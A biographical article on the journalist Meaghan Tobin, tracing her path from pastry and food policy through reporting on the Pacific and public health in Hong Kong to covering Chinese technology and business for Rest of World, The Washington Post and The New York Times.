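# Meaghan Tobin: the career of a technology journalist covering Asia for The New York Times

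## Education and first reporting job, to 2020

Meaghan Tobin is an American journalist based in Taipei, Taiwan, who covers technology and business in Asia, mainly China, for The New York Times. She trained as a pastry chef and then worked in food and environmental policy before taking her first newspaper job, where she wrote mostly about Pacific diplomacy and epidemics.

Most of the public detail on her early years comes from short biographies by organisations that had given her a fellowship or a job. The biographies agree on nearly everything and differ only slightly, over Taipei and Beijing.

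### Food, policy and a year in Taipei

Tobin earned her first degree, in baking and pastry arts, from Johnson & Wales University in 2010. The date comes from The Asia Foundation's *National Center for Food Safety Education and Research, National Taiwan University*, a profile written before she moved to Taipei. As part of the course, she worked for several months as a pastry chef at a resort hotel in Ireland.

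Tobin graduated from New York University in 2012 with a bachelor's degree that combined public health with food studies. Some of her classes were in international politics and economics, and she studied how political and economic forces shape the world's food and farming. She researched whether open ground on campus could support urban agriculture, and interned with regional agricultural development organisations.

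After that she became a fellow at the Meridian Institute in Washington, which mediates between parties who disagree about public policy. According to The Asia Foundation, she helped develop recommendations for local, state and national policymakers on access to nutritious food, and supported discussions that fed into the United Nations climate negotiations. She also helped the US government and foreign ministries evaluate schemes that pay developing countries for reducing deforestation. She still held the fellowship when the Luce Scholars Program sent her to Taiwan for 2014-2015.

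The Henry Luce Foundation, an American charity, launched the Luce Scholars Program in 1974 for future leaders with little exposure to Asia. Scholars receive a stipend, language training and a work placement, according to Wellesley College's *Zoë Sobel ’14, 2019 Luce Scholar* (2019). In 2019, 70 American colleges and institutions nominated 162 candidates, and the programme took 18. Honors Carolina's *Luce Scholars Program* gives the usual timetable as orientation in late June, then intensive language study in Asia, then a placement of about ten months, from September to the next July.

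Tobin's placement was at the National Center for Food Safety Education and Research, a partly government-funded body within National Taiwan University's food science institute. The Asia Foundation, which oversees the programme in Asia, expected her to support the centre's research, the institute, a food protection association and an academic journal of traditional and complementary medicine. The placement suited her degree and her work at Meridian.

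The Henry Luce Foundation's *Meaghan Tobin*, her entry in its directory of scholars, lists journalism as her field of interest, which doesn't quite fit this account. But the foundation wrote the entry after she had become a reporter in Hong Kong, and the earlier profile doesn't mention journalism, so the label may just reflect her later work.

*Washington Post hires Tobin to cover China tech and business* (Roush, 2022), a hiring notice on a website about business journalism, describes the Taipei year differently. It presents her as a Luce Scholar studying Mandarin at National Taiwan University and does not mention the food safety centre. The two accounts are probably compatible, since the centre belongs to the university and Luce Scholars get language training as well as a placement. A newspaper introducing a Mandarin-speaking correspondent also had good reason to mention the language and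 leave out the food science. The two foundations are better sources on what she went to Taipei to do, because one paid for the year and the other oversaw it. It is less certain whether she took her Mandarin classes at the same university or elsewhere in the city.

### Fletcher and Beijing

Tobin has a master's degree in law and diplomacy from the Fletcher School, Tufts University's graduate school of international affairs in Massachusetts. She was an editor of the school's journal, The Fletcher Forum of World Affairs. According to the Henry Luce Foundation, her thesis focused on urban planning and political change in Indonesia, Myanmar and Taiwan.

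She knew at least two of those places firsthand. Besides the year in Taipei, she spent a summer during graduate school as a visiting researcher at Yangon Heritage Trust, in Myanmar's largest city, where she contributed to a plan to conserve the city's historic architecture. Judging by the biographies, she had by this point moved from food to the politics of Asian cities.

She also spent a year in Beijing studying Mandarin on a Boren Fellowship. Roush identifies her course as the Stanford-Tsinghua Inter-University Program, an intensive program at Tsinghua University. The US government awards the fellowship to graduate students who combine language and cultural study abroad with a project of their own, in regions it considers critical to national security. The current maximum is $25,000 for a stay of 25 to 52 weeks, according to DLNSEO's *Boren Awards*, a page from the Defense Department's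 language education office.

Neither the Fletcher degree nor the Beijing year has a public date, but both most likely fall between the end of the Taipei placement in 2015 and Tobin's first newspaper job in 2018. *Boren Graduate Fellowship*, a University of Oregon guide for applicants, states that fellows must stay enrolled in their graduate programmes and may not graduate until the fellowship ends. If this current rule also applied in Tobin's time, she went to Beijing before Tufts awarded her degree, though no biography confirms that order.

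Accounts differ on when she started in journalism. Roush dates her career from 2018, when she became a reporter in Hong Kong, but the Henry Luce Foundation mentions freelance writing she did outside the fellowship during her year in Beijing. The foundation names no publication or article, so it is unclear how much she wrote or about what.

A third biography, in *Meaghan Tobin*, the South China Morning Post's feed of her articles, says she spent almost ten years in journalism and policy work in Washington, Taipei and Beijing. This does little to settle when she began reporting, because the figure combines reporting with policy work and, counted back from 2020, has to include the Meridian job. The simplest explanation is that The Washington Post counted from her first staff position. If so, 2018 is a sound date for the start of her salaried reporting, but a little late for her first work as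 a journalist.

### The South China Morning Post

The South China Morning Post is an English-language daily in Hong Kong. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, bought it in 2016 and owned it throughout Tobin's time there. She covered geopolitics, foreign policy and public health in Southeast Asia and the Pacific, much of it for This Week in Asia, the paper's regional section.

The feed holds fifty items, dated from 8 August 2019 to 13 March 2020. About a quarter concern Pacific island states. Others cover Russian arms sales in Southeast Asia, student protests in Indonesia, the turmoil on Hong Kong's campuses and a failed Coca-Cola campaign in Nepal. In August 2019 the paper ran an interview, conducted in Dili, in which East Timor's foreign minister dismissed reports of a US$16 billion Chinese loan as a hoax. Chinese technology comes up occasionally, usually because a government in the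 region was worried about it.

In August 2019, Tobin was the sole author of *In Myanmar, 5G tests in Yangon, but a seven-week web blackout*, an early example of her writing about the politics of technology. She reported that Mytel, a phone company with military backing, had announced the country's first successful test of 5G, the fastest generation of mobile network. Meanwhile, an estimated 1 million people in nine townships of Rakhine and Chin states, in the west, had been without internet access since 21 June.

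The authorities said the shutdown would stop the Arakan Army, a separatist group, from organising. Tobin reported that fighting had continued and that accounts linked to the group were still active on Twitter and other platforms, where users organised and raised money. The shutdown instead harmed students, small business owners and other residents.

Her most sustained subject was the contest between China and Taiwan for diplomatic recognition. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and refuses formal relations with any state that recognises the government in Taipei, so small countries must choose between them. In August 2019, by the South China Morning Post's count, 17 states still recognised Taiwan, including six in the Pacific. By late November, only 15 did, including four in the Pacific.

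The Solomon Islands, with more than 600,000 people, was the largest of the Pacific six. On 13 September Tobin and her colleague John Power reported, in *Choose Beijing over Taipei, Solomon Islands task force recommends*, that a parliamentary task force favoured China. The prime minister, Manasseh Sogavare, had already called Taiwan "completely useless to us" in July. Tobin and Power quoted two politicians who disagreed about the timing: the opposition leader thought there might be an outcome by November, while a cabinet minister had said parliament would not vote that year. The government switched to China before the end of September.

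Tobin returned to the story on 28 December, in the South China Morning Post's *The Solomon Islands switched recognition to Beijing*. The article covered Malaita, the country's largest province, whose leaders opposed the switch. About a dozen former militants had appeared there in November. The provincial premier, Daniel Suidani, suggested that the national government had sent them to intimidate the province. The men denied it and said they had come for a public dialogue about the decision. The feed credits this article and the later ones to Tobin but shows no co-authors, so colleagues may have contributed to some of them.

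A good deal of money was at stake in the quarrel. A Chinese state railway company had proposed US$825 million for a gold mine on Guadalcanal, the island where the capital is. A Chinese property company had tried to lease the whole island of Tulagi, but the government had turned it down. The United States, Australia and New Zealand were interested in funding a deep-water port in Malaita. The province had vowed to refuse Chinese development loans and said it would consider independence if the public wanted it.

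The article gives more space to Malaita's side than to the prime minister's, partly because his spokesman did not answer requests for comment. It includes some balance from the country's incoming ambassador to the United Nations, who expected the rivalry to reach the islands whatever they did and thought they could gain from both powers.

Her article closest to her later beat was probably *US-China tech war’s new battleground*, published in the South China Morning Post on 13 December 2019, about the cables that carry internet traffic under the Pacific. It describes a market in which Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had laid thousands of kilometres of cable, to Washington's growing concern. A panel under the US Department of Justice was holding up a nearly complete trans-Pacific cable because of its Chinese investor. In the Solomon Islands, a state-owned company had agreed to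 a cable project with Huawei in mid-2017. Within months, Australia put up US$67 million for a rival line, to be built by a Nokia subsidiary.

The article gives the customers as much attention as the contest. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 11 million people in the Pacific island countries and Papua New Guinea had a wired internet connection. Tonga, which depended on a single cable, had lost all internet access for two weeks that January after the cable was damaged. The chief executive of a small cable company in Vanuatu complained that Australia's project had undercut private businesses like his. The article covers China's technology industry from the islands' perspective, as a supplier and a security worry, and Tobin was not yet writing about the industry's inner workings.

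The rest of her beat was public health, which she had studied at New York University. In *How did Samoa’s measles outbreak start?*, published in the South China Morning Post on 7 December 2019, she explained an epidemic that had killed 65 people in a country of 200,000. She traced it to July 2018, when two infants died after nurses mixed a vaccine incorrectly. Many people blamed the vaccine itself, campaigners at home and abroad encouraged the fear on social media, and immunisation fell to 31 per cent. The virus therefore spread easily after an infected traveller arrived from New Zealand in early October 2019.

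She then compared Samoa with its neighbours in Asia. Singapore, with 95 per cent vaccination coverage, had recorded 158 measles cases that year, while the Philippines, with 67 per cent, had recorded more than 42,000. The Philippines has a much larger population, so the raw totals exaggerate the effect of vaccination, but the gap is far too wide for population alone to explain.

Health became Tobin's main subject a month later. On 9 January 2020, two weeks before China locked down Wuhan, she wrote that officials from Tokyo to Kuala Lumpur were stockpiling protective gear and preparing isolation beds for a viral pneumonia that Chinese scientists had traced to a new coronavirus. Of the fifteen items in the South China Morning Post's feed from that day on, eleven are about the virus. She followed the cruise ships Diamond Princess, where known infections rose from 10 to more than 600 in two weeks,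 and Westerdam, which five ports refused to admit. On 13 March she explained why the World Health Organisation had begun to call the outbreak a pandemic.

That is the last article in the feed, and according to the paper, she stopped working there in April 2020. Roush writes that she moved to New York during the pandemic, after four years in Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, first as a student and then as a journalist. He doesn't give the month of the move or the reason for it.

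## China technology reporting at Rest of World and The Washington Post

Tobin became a specialist in Chinese technology after leaving Asia. By 2021 she was writing for Rest of World, a nonprofit news site in New York that Sophie Schmidt launched in 2020 to report on technology outside the West. Roush described her as the site's China technology reporter when he announced her next job in December 2022.

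Her start date is less clear. Longform, a website that recommended long magazine articles, lists an August 2021 Rest of World article under her name alone, so she was writing for the site sixteen months after she left the South China Morning Post. She may not have been on staff yet, because the site relies heavily on freelancers. Schmidt said there were more than 400 of them in a letter to donors, which appears in Talking Biz News' *Rest of World to cease publication as standalone in 2027* (2026).

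In the same letter, Schmidt told donors that Rest of World would stop publishing independently at the end of January 2027 and was looking for an organisation to take over its name and catalogue. *Rest of World faces prospect of shutting down* (Tani, 2026) reports that the social media and search traffic the site depended on had disappeared. The catalogue includes most of what Tobin wrote between her two newspaper jobs.

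### Bitcoin miners in Texas

*Why China's crypto cowboys are fleeing to Texas*, published by Rest of World in August 2021, follows three executives of the Hong Kong company Poolin around Texas. They toured power plants, tried on cowboy hats and learned to handle AR-15 rifles. Bitcoin miners combine their computing power in pools, and Poolin's was the second largest in the world. Miners earn new bitcoins by having computers solve mathematical puzzles, so they need a great deal of cheap electricity.

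The executives were in Texas because China's State Council, the country's cabinet, had banned cryptocurrency mining and trading on 21 May. Coal-powered sites in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia closed first, then hydroelectric ones in Yunnan and Sichuan. Some miners flew their machines to Kazakhstan, which had cheap coal and permissive rules but had added only about 3 gigawatts of generating capacity in two decades. Texas had a deregulated electricity grid and was eager to attract the miners.

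Tobin noted the irony that people who hoped to replace the world's financial system with one that needed no central authority now wanted, above all, a government with predictable policies. Alejandro De La Torre, a Poolin vice president, said the company was tired of instability and that the American government would not close a business overnight. But months after the ban, Poolin and other large Chinese miners were still struggling to settle in Texas.

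The ban was not the only reason for the exodus. China's share of the world's mining output had already dropped from about 65 per cent in April 2020 to 46 per cent by the time of the crackdown, and Poolin and other pools had been looking for cheap power abroad. Tobin included those figures, although they are slightly at odds with her opening description of a company thrown into chaos.

Her article on Pacific internet cables had described Huawei mainly from the viewpoint of its customers and of worried governments. Here she wrote about what Chinese technology managers wanted and what their government had done to them.

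### How Shein sold clothes

Rest of World's feature on Shein pursued the same interest by examining a business in much more detail. The feature was out by 15 December 2021, when the industry site Asia Garment Hub listed it as *How Shein beat Amazon at its own game*. Shein is an online retailer with Chinese origins that sells cheap clothes abroad, mostly to women in their teens and twenties. In June 2021 it accounted for 28 per cent of fast-fashion sales in the United States, almost as much as H&M and Zara combined.

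The reporters spent six months interviewing manufacturers, shoppers and industry experts in China and the United States, collecting product and social media data, and buying clothes to compare. They began with Julia King, a 20-year-old art student in Texas who had found a child's knitted vest in a secondhand shop, photographed herself in it and sold it online for $22. About a month later, a Chinese shopping site was using her photograph to sell a copy. More copies then appeared on Amazon, Walmart, AliExpress and Shein.

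Shein's part in this trade depended on software that connected it to about 6,000 Chinese factories, each with its own account. Shein used the system to commission designs, some original and others chosen from what the factories already made. It started with a small order, often a few dozen pieces, so it had little left over if a garment didn't sell. The software tracked how shoppers responded. If a garment sold, the factory saw the sales in its account, along with an instruction to make more.

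Zara typically asked a manufacturer for at least 2,000 items in 30 days, while Shein asked for as few as 100 in as little as 10 days. Shein could therefore try out 20 styles with the same number of garments as one minimum Zara order. It added between 2,000 and 10,000 styles to its app each day in the second half of 2021. One market analyst found that more than 70 per cent of the products on its website were less than three months old, compared with 53 per cent at Zara and 40 per cent at H&M.

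Factories put up with such small, hurried orders partly because Shein paid on time. Late payment was a serious problem for Chinese manufacturers.

The reporters thought Amazon was a better comparison than Zara because Shein worked like a large online marketplace. It linked thousands of independent factories to foreign shoppers, employed almost none of the people who made the clothes and did not manage most of the stock itself. The Hustle, a business newsletter, highlighted this comparison in its summary of the feature.

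From about 2013, Amazon recruited Chinese manufacturers to sell directly to its customers, which taught them what foreign shoppers wanted. By 2020, 40 per cent of Amazon's outside sellers were in China. Many of them came to resent its fees and changing rules, and in September 2021 it banned hundreds of Chinese merchants over allegedly fake reviews. Shein recruited suppliers from among these unhappy sellers. It also sold thousands of its own products on Amazon.

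The comparison fits the structure of Shein's business better than its speed. Shein left much of the work, and of the risk of unsold stock, to other companies, which a description of it as just a faster Zara would miss. But it commissioned clothes and set the deadlines, much as a fashion chain does, and the reporters themselves compared it with Zara and H&M whenever they wanted to show how quickly it moved.

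Much of the account of the software comes from one supplier, Lin Zhen, whose clothing company in Fujian province earned nearly $100 million a year abroad. Lin had used the system himself, but he also viewed Shein, his customer, favorably. Shein's spokesperson would say little about the software, but the company confirmed the most important part, that it began with small batches and reordered what sold.

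The evidence on working conditions is thinner. The reporters relied on earlier work by Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, for their account of long shifts in workshops that supplied Shein. They quoted one garment worker, a knitting machine operator who described overtime as "a certainty", but the operator's factory did not supply Shein. The quote is reasonable evidence about the industry but weak evidence about Shein. Shein said it was committed to high labour standards and took immediate action when a supplier broke its code of conduct.

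As a test, the reporters ordered five items from different shops, along with what looked like the same items on AliExpress. Most of the pairs differed in colour, material or stitching, and only the yellow platform clogs were indistinguishable from the AliExpress version. This suggested that many lookalikes came from factories copying one another, although shoppers often assumed that they came from the same factory. Five pairs is a very small sample, but it was enough to show that this assumption could be wrong.

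### The 2022 SOPA Award

The feature was half of "How Asia's supply chain kept churning", an entry in the annual journalism awards of the Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA), which have global, regional and Chinese-language groups. SOPA's *Excellence in Business Reporting* (2022) lists the entry as the winner of the regional Award for Excellence. Frontier Myanmar's "The cost of the coup" received an honourable mention.

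The other half was about Vietnam, where multinational companies had gone to great lengths to keep their factories running during the pandemic. The judges called the entry a "fascinating, detailed look" at two important supply chain issues. They praised the Shein story for explaining how the company rose and how its business model competed with Amazon. They thought the Vietnam story would give compliance managers nightmares.

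SOPA credits the entry as a whole to Lam Le, Louise Matsakis, Tobin and Wency Chen, and does not specify who worked on which of its two stories. Tobin most likely worked on the Shein feature, since she covered Chinese technology, but the prize was for joint work and the feature should not be credited to her alone.

### Delivery drivers under zero-Covid

On 31 March 2022 Rest of World published a report by Tobin and her colleague Viola Zhou on the people who kept Chinese cities supplied during lockdowns. Under China's zero-Covid policy at the time, the authorities tried to stamp out every outbreak, even if that meant locking down a whole city. The report combined Tobin's new beat with public health, which she had covered in Hong Kong.

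*China’s gig workers pay a heavy price for the country’s zero-Covid policy* (Tobin and Zhou, 2022) opens with Luo Chuan, who delivered meals and groceries in Shenzhen for the Chinese delivery company Meituan. He was resting at home when he heard that the city was about to lock down. He grabbed his jacket, helmet and phone battery and rode off on his scooter, presumably because he could not earn money if he was shut in at home.

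Tobin and Zhou argued that the restrictions affected workers unequally. White-collar staff at the big technology companies could mostly work from home, but delivery drivers and factory workers could not, so lockdowns forced them into difficult decisions about work. After more than two years of restrictions, workers and labour experts described growing fatigue. The lockdowns had made already precarious jobs less predictable.

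Drivers also faced prejudice, even though the city depended on them during lockdown. Most were men who had moved from the countryside, and they already stood apart from the city residents they served. Their work brought them into contact with many people when everyone was afraid of infection. Huang, an interviewee, said the pandemic had intensified discrimination and that people had come to see drivers as carriers of the virus.

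This labour reporting is better supported than the Shein feature because the workers quoted were living under the policy. The interviews cannot show how common their experiences were among China's delivery drivers, but the basic inequality does not depend on that evidence, because drivers cannot work from home.

### A China correspondent in Taiwan

The Washington Post hired Tobin as a China correspondent for business and technology. Roush posted the news on 22 December 2022 and said she would start on 23 January 2023. She was to spend several weeks in the newsroom and then move to Taiwan, where she had lived as a Luce Scholar.

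The Washington Post wanted more coverage of technology in China and the rest of Asia, both as "an instrument of government power" and as a force for change in the world. Tobin's Mandarin and her work at Rest of World made her a stronger candidate. The new beat was broader than her old one, since a story could be about state policy as easily as shopping apps or delivery drivers.

Tobin's new colleagues were Lily Kuo, the China bureau chief, and Christian Shepherd, another correspondent, both in Taiwan. They worked with four researchers: Pei-Lin Wu and Vic Chiang in Taipei, Theodora Wu in Hong Kong, and Lyric Li in Seoul. Including Tobin, the China team had seven people, none of them in mainland China.

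The paper had to do this because in March 2020 China had revoked the credentials of most American journalists working there for The Washington Post, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Foreign reporters need those credentials and a journalist visa to be based in the mainland. Nearly three years later, The Washington Post was still trying to persuade the Chinese authorities to let its correspondents return to Beijing, and Roush said Tobin would be based in Taiwan "at least initially".

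Conditions had also worsened for the foreign journalists who remained. Glaser and Feng (2022), in *China Global Podcast*, drew on the annual report of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China to describe tighter visa restrictions, harassment, surveillance and a risk of expulsion or arrest. CSCC's *Reporting From a Rising China* (2022), a podcast page from a China studies centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the much smaller Western press presence to both political tension and Covid.

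China had begun to dismantle zero-Covid the month Tobin took the job, and the CSCC page, dated 31 December, describes the prospects for a return to reporting on the ground as better than they had been for years. But reopening the border could not by itself restore anyone's credentials. An undated copy of a Washington Post job advertisement, *China Bureau Chief*, also places the head of the China bureau in Taiwan. This may mean the arrangement lasted, but without a date the advertisement can't show for how long.

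Journalists could still report seriously on China from outside the country. The Wall Street Journal won SOPA's 2022 Scoop Award in the global and regional group for its coverage of Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, and the judges commended its reporters for still getting exclusives after most of them had been expelled. Tobin also had some experience of reporting from outside China. The product data and test purchases behind the Shein feature did not require her to be based in Beijing, and she had come across Poolin's story in Texas. Taipei would at least put her back in the region, in a Mandarin-speaking city she already knew.

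## Reporting for The New York Times from Taipei

Tobin moved from The Washington Post to The New York Times sometime between early 2023 and April 2025. No public source gives a more precise date. She was only just joining the Post in December 2022, according to Roush's notice that month. The earliest firmly dated evidence that she worked at the Times is a feature on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, though she could have joined well before it appeared. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted it on 11 April 2025 as *How TikTok's parent, ByteDance, became an AI powerhouse*, and The Straits Times in Singapore ran it three days later under her name.

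In a video caption from spring 2025, the Times called her a correspondent covering business in Asia, while Prowly's *Media Database*, a directory for publicists, lists her as "Asia Technology Correspondent". The two titles are compatible because the Times runs its technology coverage in the region from its business desk.

Prowly also lists her location as the United States, probably because the newspaper is based there. Another directory, Reporters.io, lists her in Taipei in an undated profile, and the ByteDance feature of April 2025 carried a Taipei dateline. Nothing suggests that she has left since, but there is no direct evidence of her base in late 2026.

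In February 2026 the Times made Dai Wakabayashi its Asia business editor, in charge of business, economics and technology coverage across the region, including China. The staff memo, which Roush published in *NYTimes taps new Asia editor for biz news desk* (2026), does not mention Tobin. If Tobin still holds the same job, her work is now overseen by Wakabayashi, who is based in Seoul and has covered the Chinese economy.

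American reporters without mainland press credentials usually settled for Taipei, but Tobin was still able to go to China. One of her July 2025 articles has a Hangzhou dateline, which normally means the reporter was in the city.

### ByteDance and its data

*How TikTok's Parent, ByteDance, Became an AI Powerhouse* (Tobin, 2025), a feature from April 2025, described how a company known for short videos had become a leading developer of AI. Tobin started with the size of ByteDance's audience. TikTok claimed 170 million users in the United States. In China, about 700 million people used Douyin, the domestic version, and 300 million read headlines on Toutiao, a news app.

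ByteDance learned about people's online behavior from each video they watched or posted. For years, it had used this data to improve its recommendations and keep people on its apps. Tobin reported that the data had also helped the company expand far beyond social media and had given it an edge in the global race to build advanced AI.

Tobin's evidence included user figures and expert opinion. Counterpoint Research (2025), a market research firm, published an extract that quotes its own analyst in Beijing, Wei Sun: "ByteDance has all this data, all the time, from millions of users". Sun's judgement supports the feature's argument.

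The argument is stronger for recommendation systems, which need viewing records to predict what a person will watch next, than for chatbots, which learn mostly from text. It is less obvious how knowing which videos people finish would improve a chatbot's answers. The apps probably helped ByteDance's chatbot instead by giving the company a huge audience for it and the income to pay for it.

Later reporting supports the word "powerhouse" but gives more weight to money. ByteDance budgeted 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion, for AI in 2026, much of it for chips and research, according to Caixin Global's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026). It had also hired aggressively. Its chatbot, Doubao, had 227 million monthly users by December 2025, more than any domestic rival, and Caixin Global attributed the growth to new video and voice features. A video company might be expected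 to do these well, so ByteDance's social media business may have mattered as much for its expertise as for its data.

ByteDance has also had difficulties abroad. By March 2026 it had suspended the rollout of Seedance 2.0, its video generator, over copyright concerns. The Star's *All-in on AI* (2026) warned that data privacy, already the subject of long disputes over TikTok, could hold back the company's AI services overseas. The large store of personal data that Tobin described as an advantage may therefore also make foreign governments and customers hesitate.

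### The start-up scene in Hangzhou

Three months later Tobin wrote about people at the other end of the industry, most of whom had not yet started a company. *The Coders' Village at the Heart of China's AI Frenzy* (Tobin, 2025) opens on a Saturday afternoon in Liangzhu, a quiet suburb of Hangzhou. Dozens of people sat on the grass around a backyard stage while would-be founders talked about their ideas. Some of the audience slouched over laptops, vaping and drinking strawberry Frappuccinos. Investors listened to pitches in the kitchen.

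Hangzhou is home to the AI developer DeepSeek and to Alibaba, the e-commerce company that owned the South China Morning Post when Tobin worked there. Both companies helped attract engineers to the city. Many of the engineers in Liangzhu said they were waiting for noncompete agreements with bigger companies such as ByteDance to expire, according to *The Startup-Filled Coder 'Village' at the Heart of China's AI Frenzy*, a summary on the technology news site Slashdot. The agreements temporarily barred them from starting rival businesses.

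This detail suggests that the big companies were both training the next group of founders and slowing them down. It also qualifies the description of the suburb as full of start-ups, since some of them could not legally exist yet.

*Prehistoric cultural site emerges as new cradle of AI innovation* (EHangzhou, 2025), published on a Hangzhou government website, describes a monthly "demo day" in Liangzhu. The host is a former product manager from Beijing who goes by the pseudonym Master Qi. The event began as a small experiment in a living room and had grown to nearly 300 participants by October 2025. Tobin may well have attended one of these gatherings, though the article doesn't mention her.

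The city has an interest in promoting itself as a centre of innovation, so its account is better evidence that the meetings took place than that they led to anything. Tobin's scene is also limited as evidence, because an afternoon of pitches can show ambition, and perhaps a shared way of life, but not how many of the founders found investors or customers. No published correction or challenge to this article or the ByteDance feature is known.

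### State money and American chips

In another 2025 article, *China Is Spending Billions to Become an A.I. Superpower*, Tobin reported that Beijing was using industrial policy to help its AI companies close the gap with American ones. Industrial policy means that a government backs industries it considers important, for example with subsidies or cheap loans, instead of leaving investment to the market.

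The Times applied the same idea to factories in an article on robots. China had set out to automate its manufacturing and now had more robots at work than the rest of the world combined. Prowly lists both articles under Tobin's name, but it never shows co-authors, so colleagues may share credit for some of the listed work.

The US government is also part of this story because of its export controls, which are limits on selling technology abroad. The controls that matter here are mainly on advanced chips, which AI companies need in large numbers to train and run their models. A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to a Chinese customer needs a licence from the US Commerce Department, which can refuse. The rules can also cover chips made outside the United States with American technology. This matters because Nvidia, the American company that designs the most sought-after AI chips,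 has most of them made in Taiwan.

Tobin's *How Washington Has Tried to Control China's Tech* traces how three presidential administrations used these export controls to try to limit China's access to advanced technology. The main dispute is whether the controls have worked, and her 2025 articles include evidence for both sides.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the controls had backfired because the attempt to cut off the flow of chips had spurred Chinese companies to "accelerate their development", Tobin reported. Huang knows the market well, but he was not neutral, because the controls were costing Nvidia sales.

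Her report that summer on an AI gathering in Shanghai partly supports the opposite view. Chinese companies were showing off their progress, but people in the industry said more chips would help them improve faster. If they were right, the shortage was still a handicap. Both claims could be true, since a shortage can slow companies down now and also give them a reason to develop replacements. Which effect is larger depends on how soon the Chinese replacements become good enough, and neither Huang's remark nor the mood at a trade event shows that.

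Nvidia then came under pressure from Beijing too. In September 2025, Chinese regulators said that one of its acquisitions had broken the country's antimonopoly law. They announced this on a day of trade talks between American and Chinese officials, which the Times noted in its summary of the story. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect a bargaining move, but it does not prove that the legal finding was groundless.

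The Financial Times had the most important exclusive on the subject. It reported that China had banned its technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, while other outlets were reporting only that Beijing was considering a ban. The controversy had begun over Washington's refusal to allow sales of the chips, but now Beijing might block the purchases itself.

Apple had a milder version of the same problem. Tobin reported that its chief executive, Tim Cook, made investment promises in Beijing similar to those he had made at the White House. During his visit to China, he also received a custom Labubu, a grinning plush toy from the Chinese retailer Pop Mart.

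### Small parcels and new markets

In 2021, Tobin described how Shein used thousands of Chinese factories to supply foreign shoppers. In 2025, she reported on the end of a tax rule that had made this kind of business cheaper by letting packages worth less than $800 enter the United States without tariffs and with little customs paperwork. Under the rule, a retailer owed duty on a container of dresses shipped to an American warehouse but owed nothing if it mailed each dress directly to its buyer.

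The exemption for goods from mainland China and Hong Kong ended on 2 May 2025. Tobin explained the change in a Times video, *How the End of a U.S. Tax Loophole Hurts Chinese Companies*. The newspaper usually called the rule a "loophole", a slightly loaded word because Congress had created the exemption on purpose. Congress had also raised the limit from $200 to $800 less than ten years earlier, although it may not have foreseen how much online retailers would use the exemption.

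Within two weeks the new system had changed again, and the Times reported that small packages from China and Hong Kong could face a tariff of 54 per cent. This was down from an initial 120 per cent, but it was still a large charge on goods that had recently been exempt.

Her other articles on the subject covered the people who had depended on the rule. *How a U.S. Tax Loophole Supercharged China's Exports* described how the trade in small parcels had connected Chinese factories directly with American shoppers. In *China's Garment Factories Face a Tipping Point After New Tariffs*, she reported that clothing makers had to consider other markets, or cheaper places to produce, both inside and outside China.

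A manufacturer that finds new customers can keep its workers, while one that moves production somewhere cheaper may keep its American customers but lose its workers. The tariff could therefore seriously harm a Chinese garment district even if the companies selling the clothes survived.

Brazil was one of the alternative markets. Tobin reported in 2025 that Chinese consumer brands, facing tariffs and scrutiny in the United States and Europe, were betting they could become household names in Latin America's biggest economy. The Times also published the story in Spanish. It describes what the companies hoped to achieve, well before there was any proof that Brazilian shoppers could replace American ones.

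She also returned to cryptocurrency, having followed Chinese bitcoin miners to Texas in 2021 after Beijing banned their business. Now she asked whether anyone would use a Chinese stablecoin, a digital token that keeps a fixed value against an ordinary currency. Hong Kong, which has its own financial rules, was welcoming the industry that the mainland had driven out, and a new law there could open the way to tokens tied to China. She also covered Eric Trump's appearance in the city, where he praised crypto's growing influence.

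### Later awards

Tobin shared a SOPA prize in 2022 but did not add to it in the two most recent sets of awards. In 2025 the Times was a finalist for the global technology award with "The Global Chip War", behind Nikkei Asia, which won, and The Wall Street Journal, which received an honourable mention. SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2025) credits the entry only to the newspaper, and several Times reporters cover chips, so there is no basis for counting it as hers, although the subject is close to her beat.

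The next year's list of winners and honourable mentions does name the journalists, and Tobin is not among them. The Associated Press won the global technology award for investigating American companies' involvement in Chinese surveillance (SOPA, 2026). The Times received an honourable mention in business reporting for a series on China's rare earths by Keith Bradsher and two colleagues. The list leaves out the other finalists, so the Times may still have entered some of Tobin's work.
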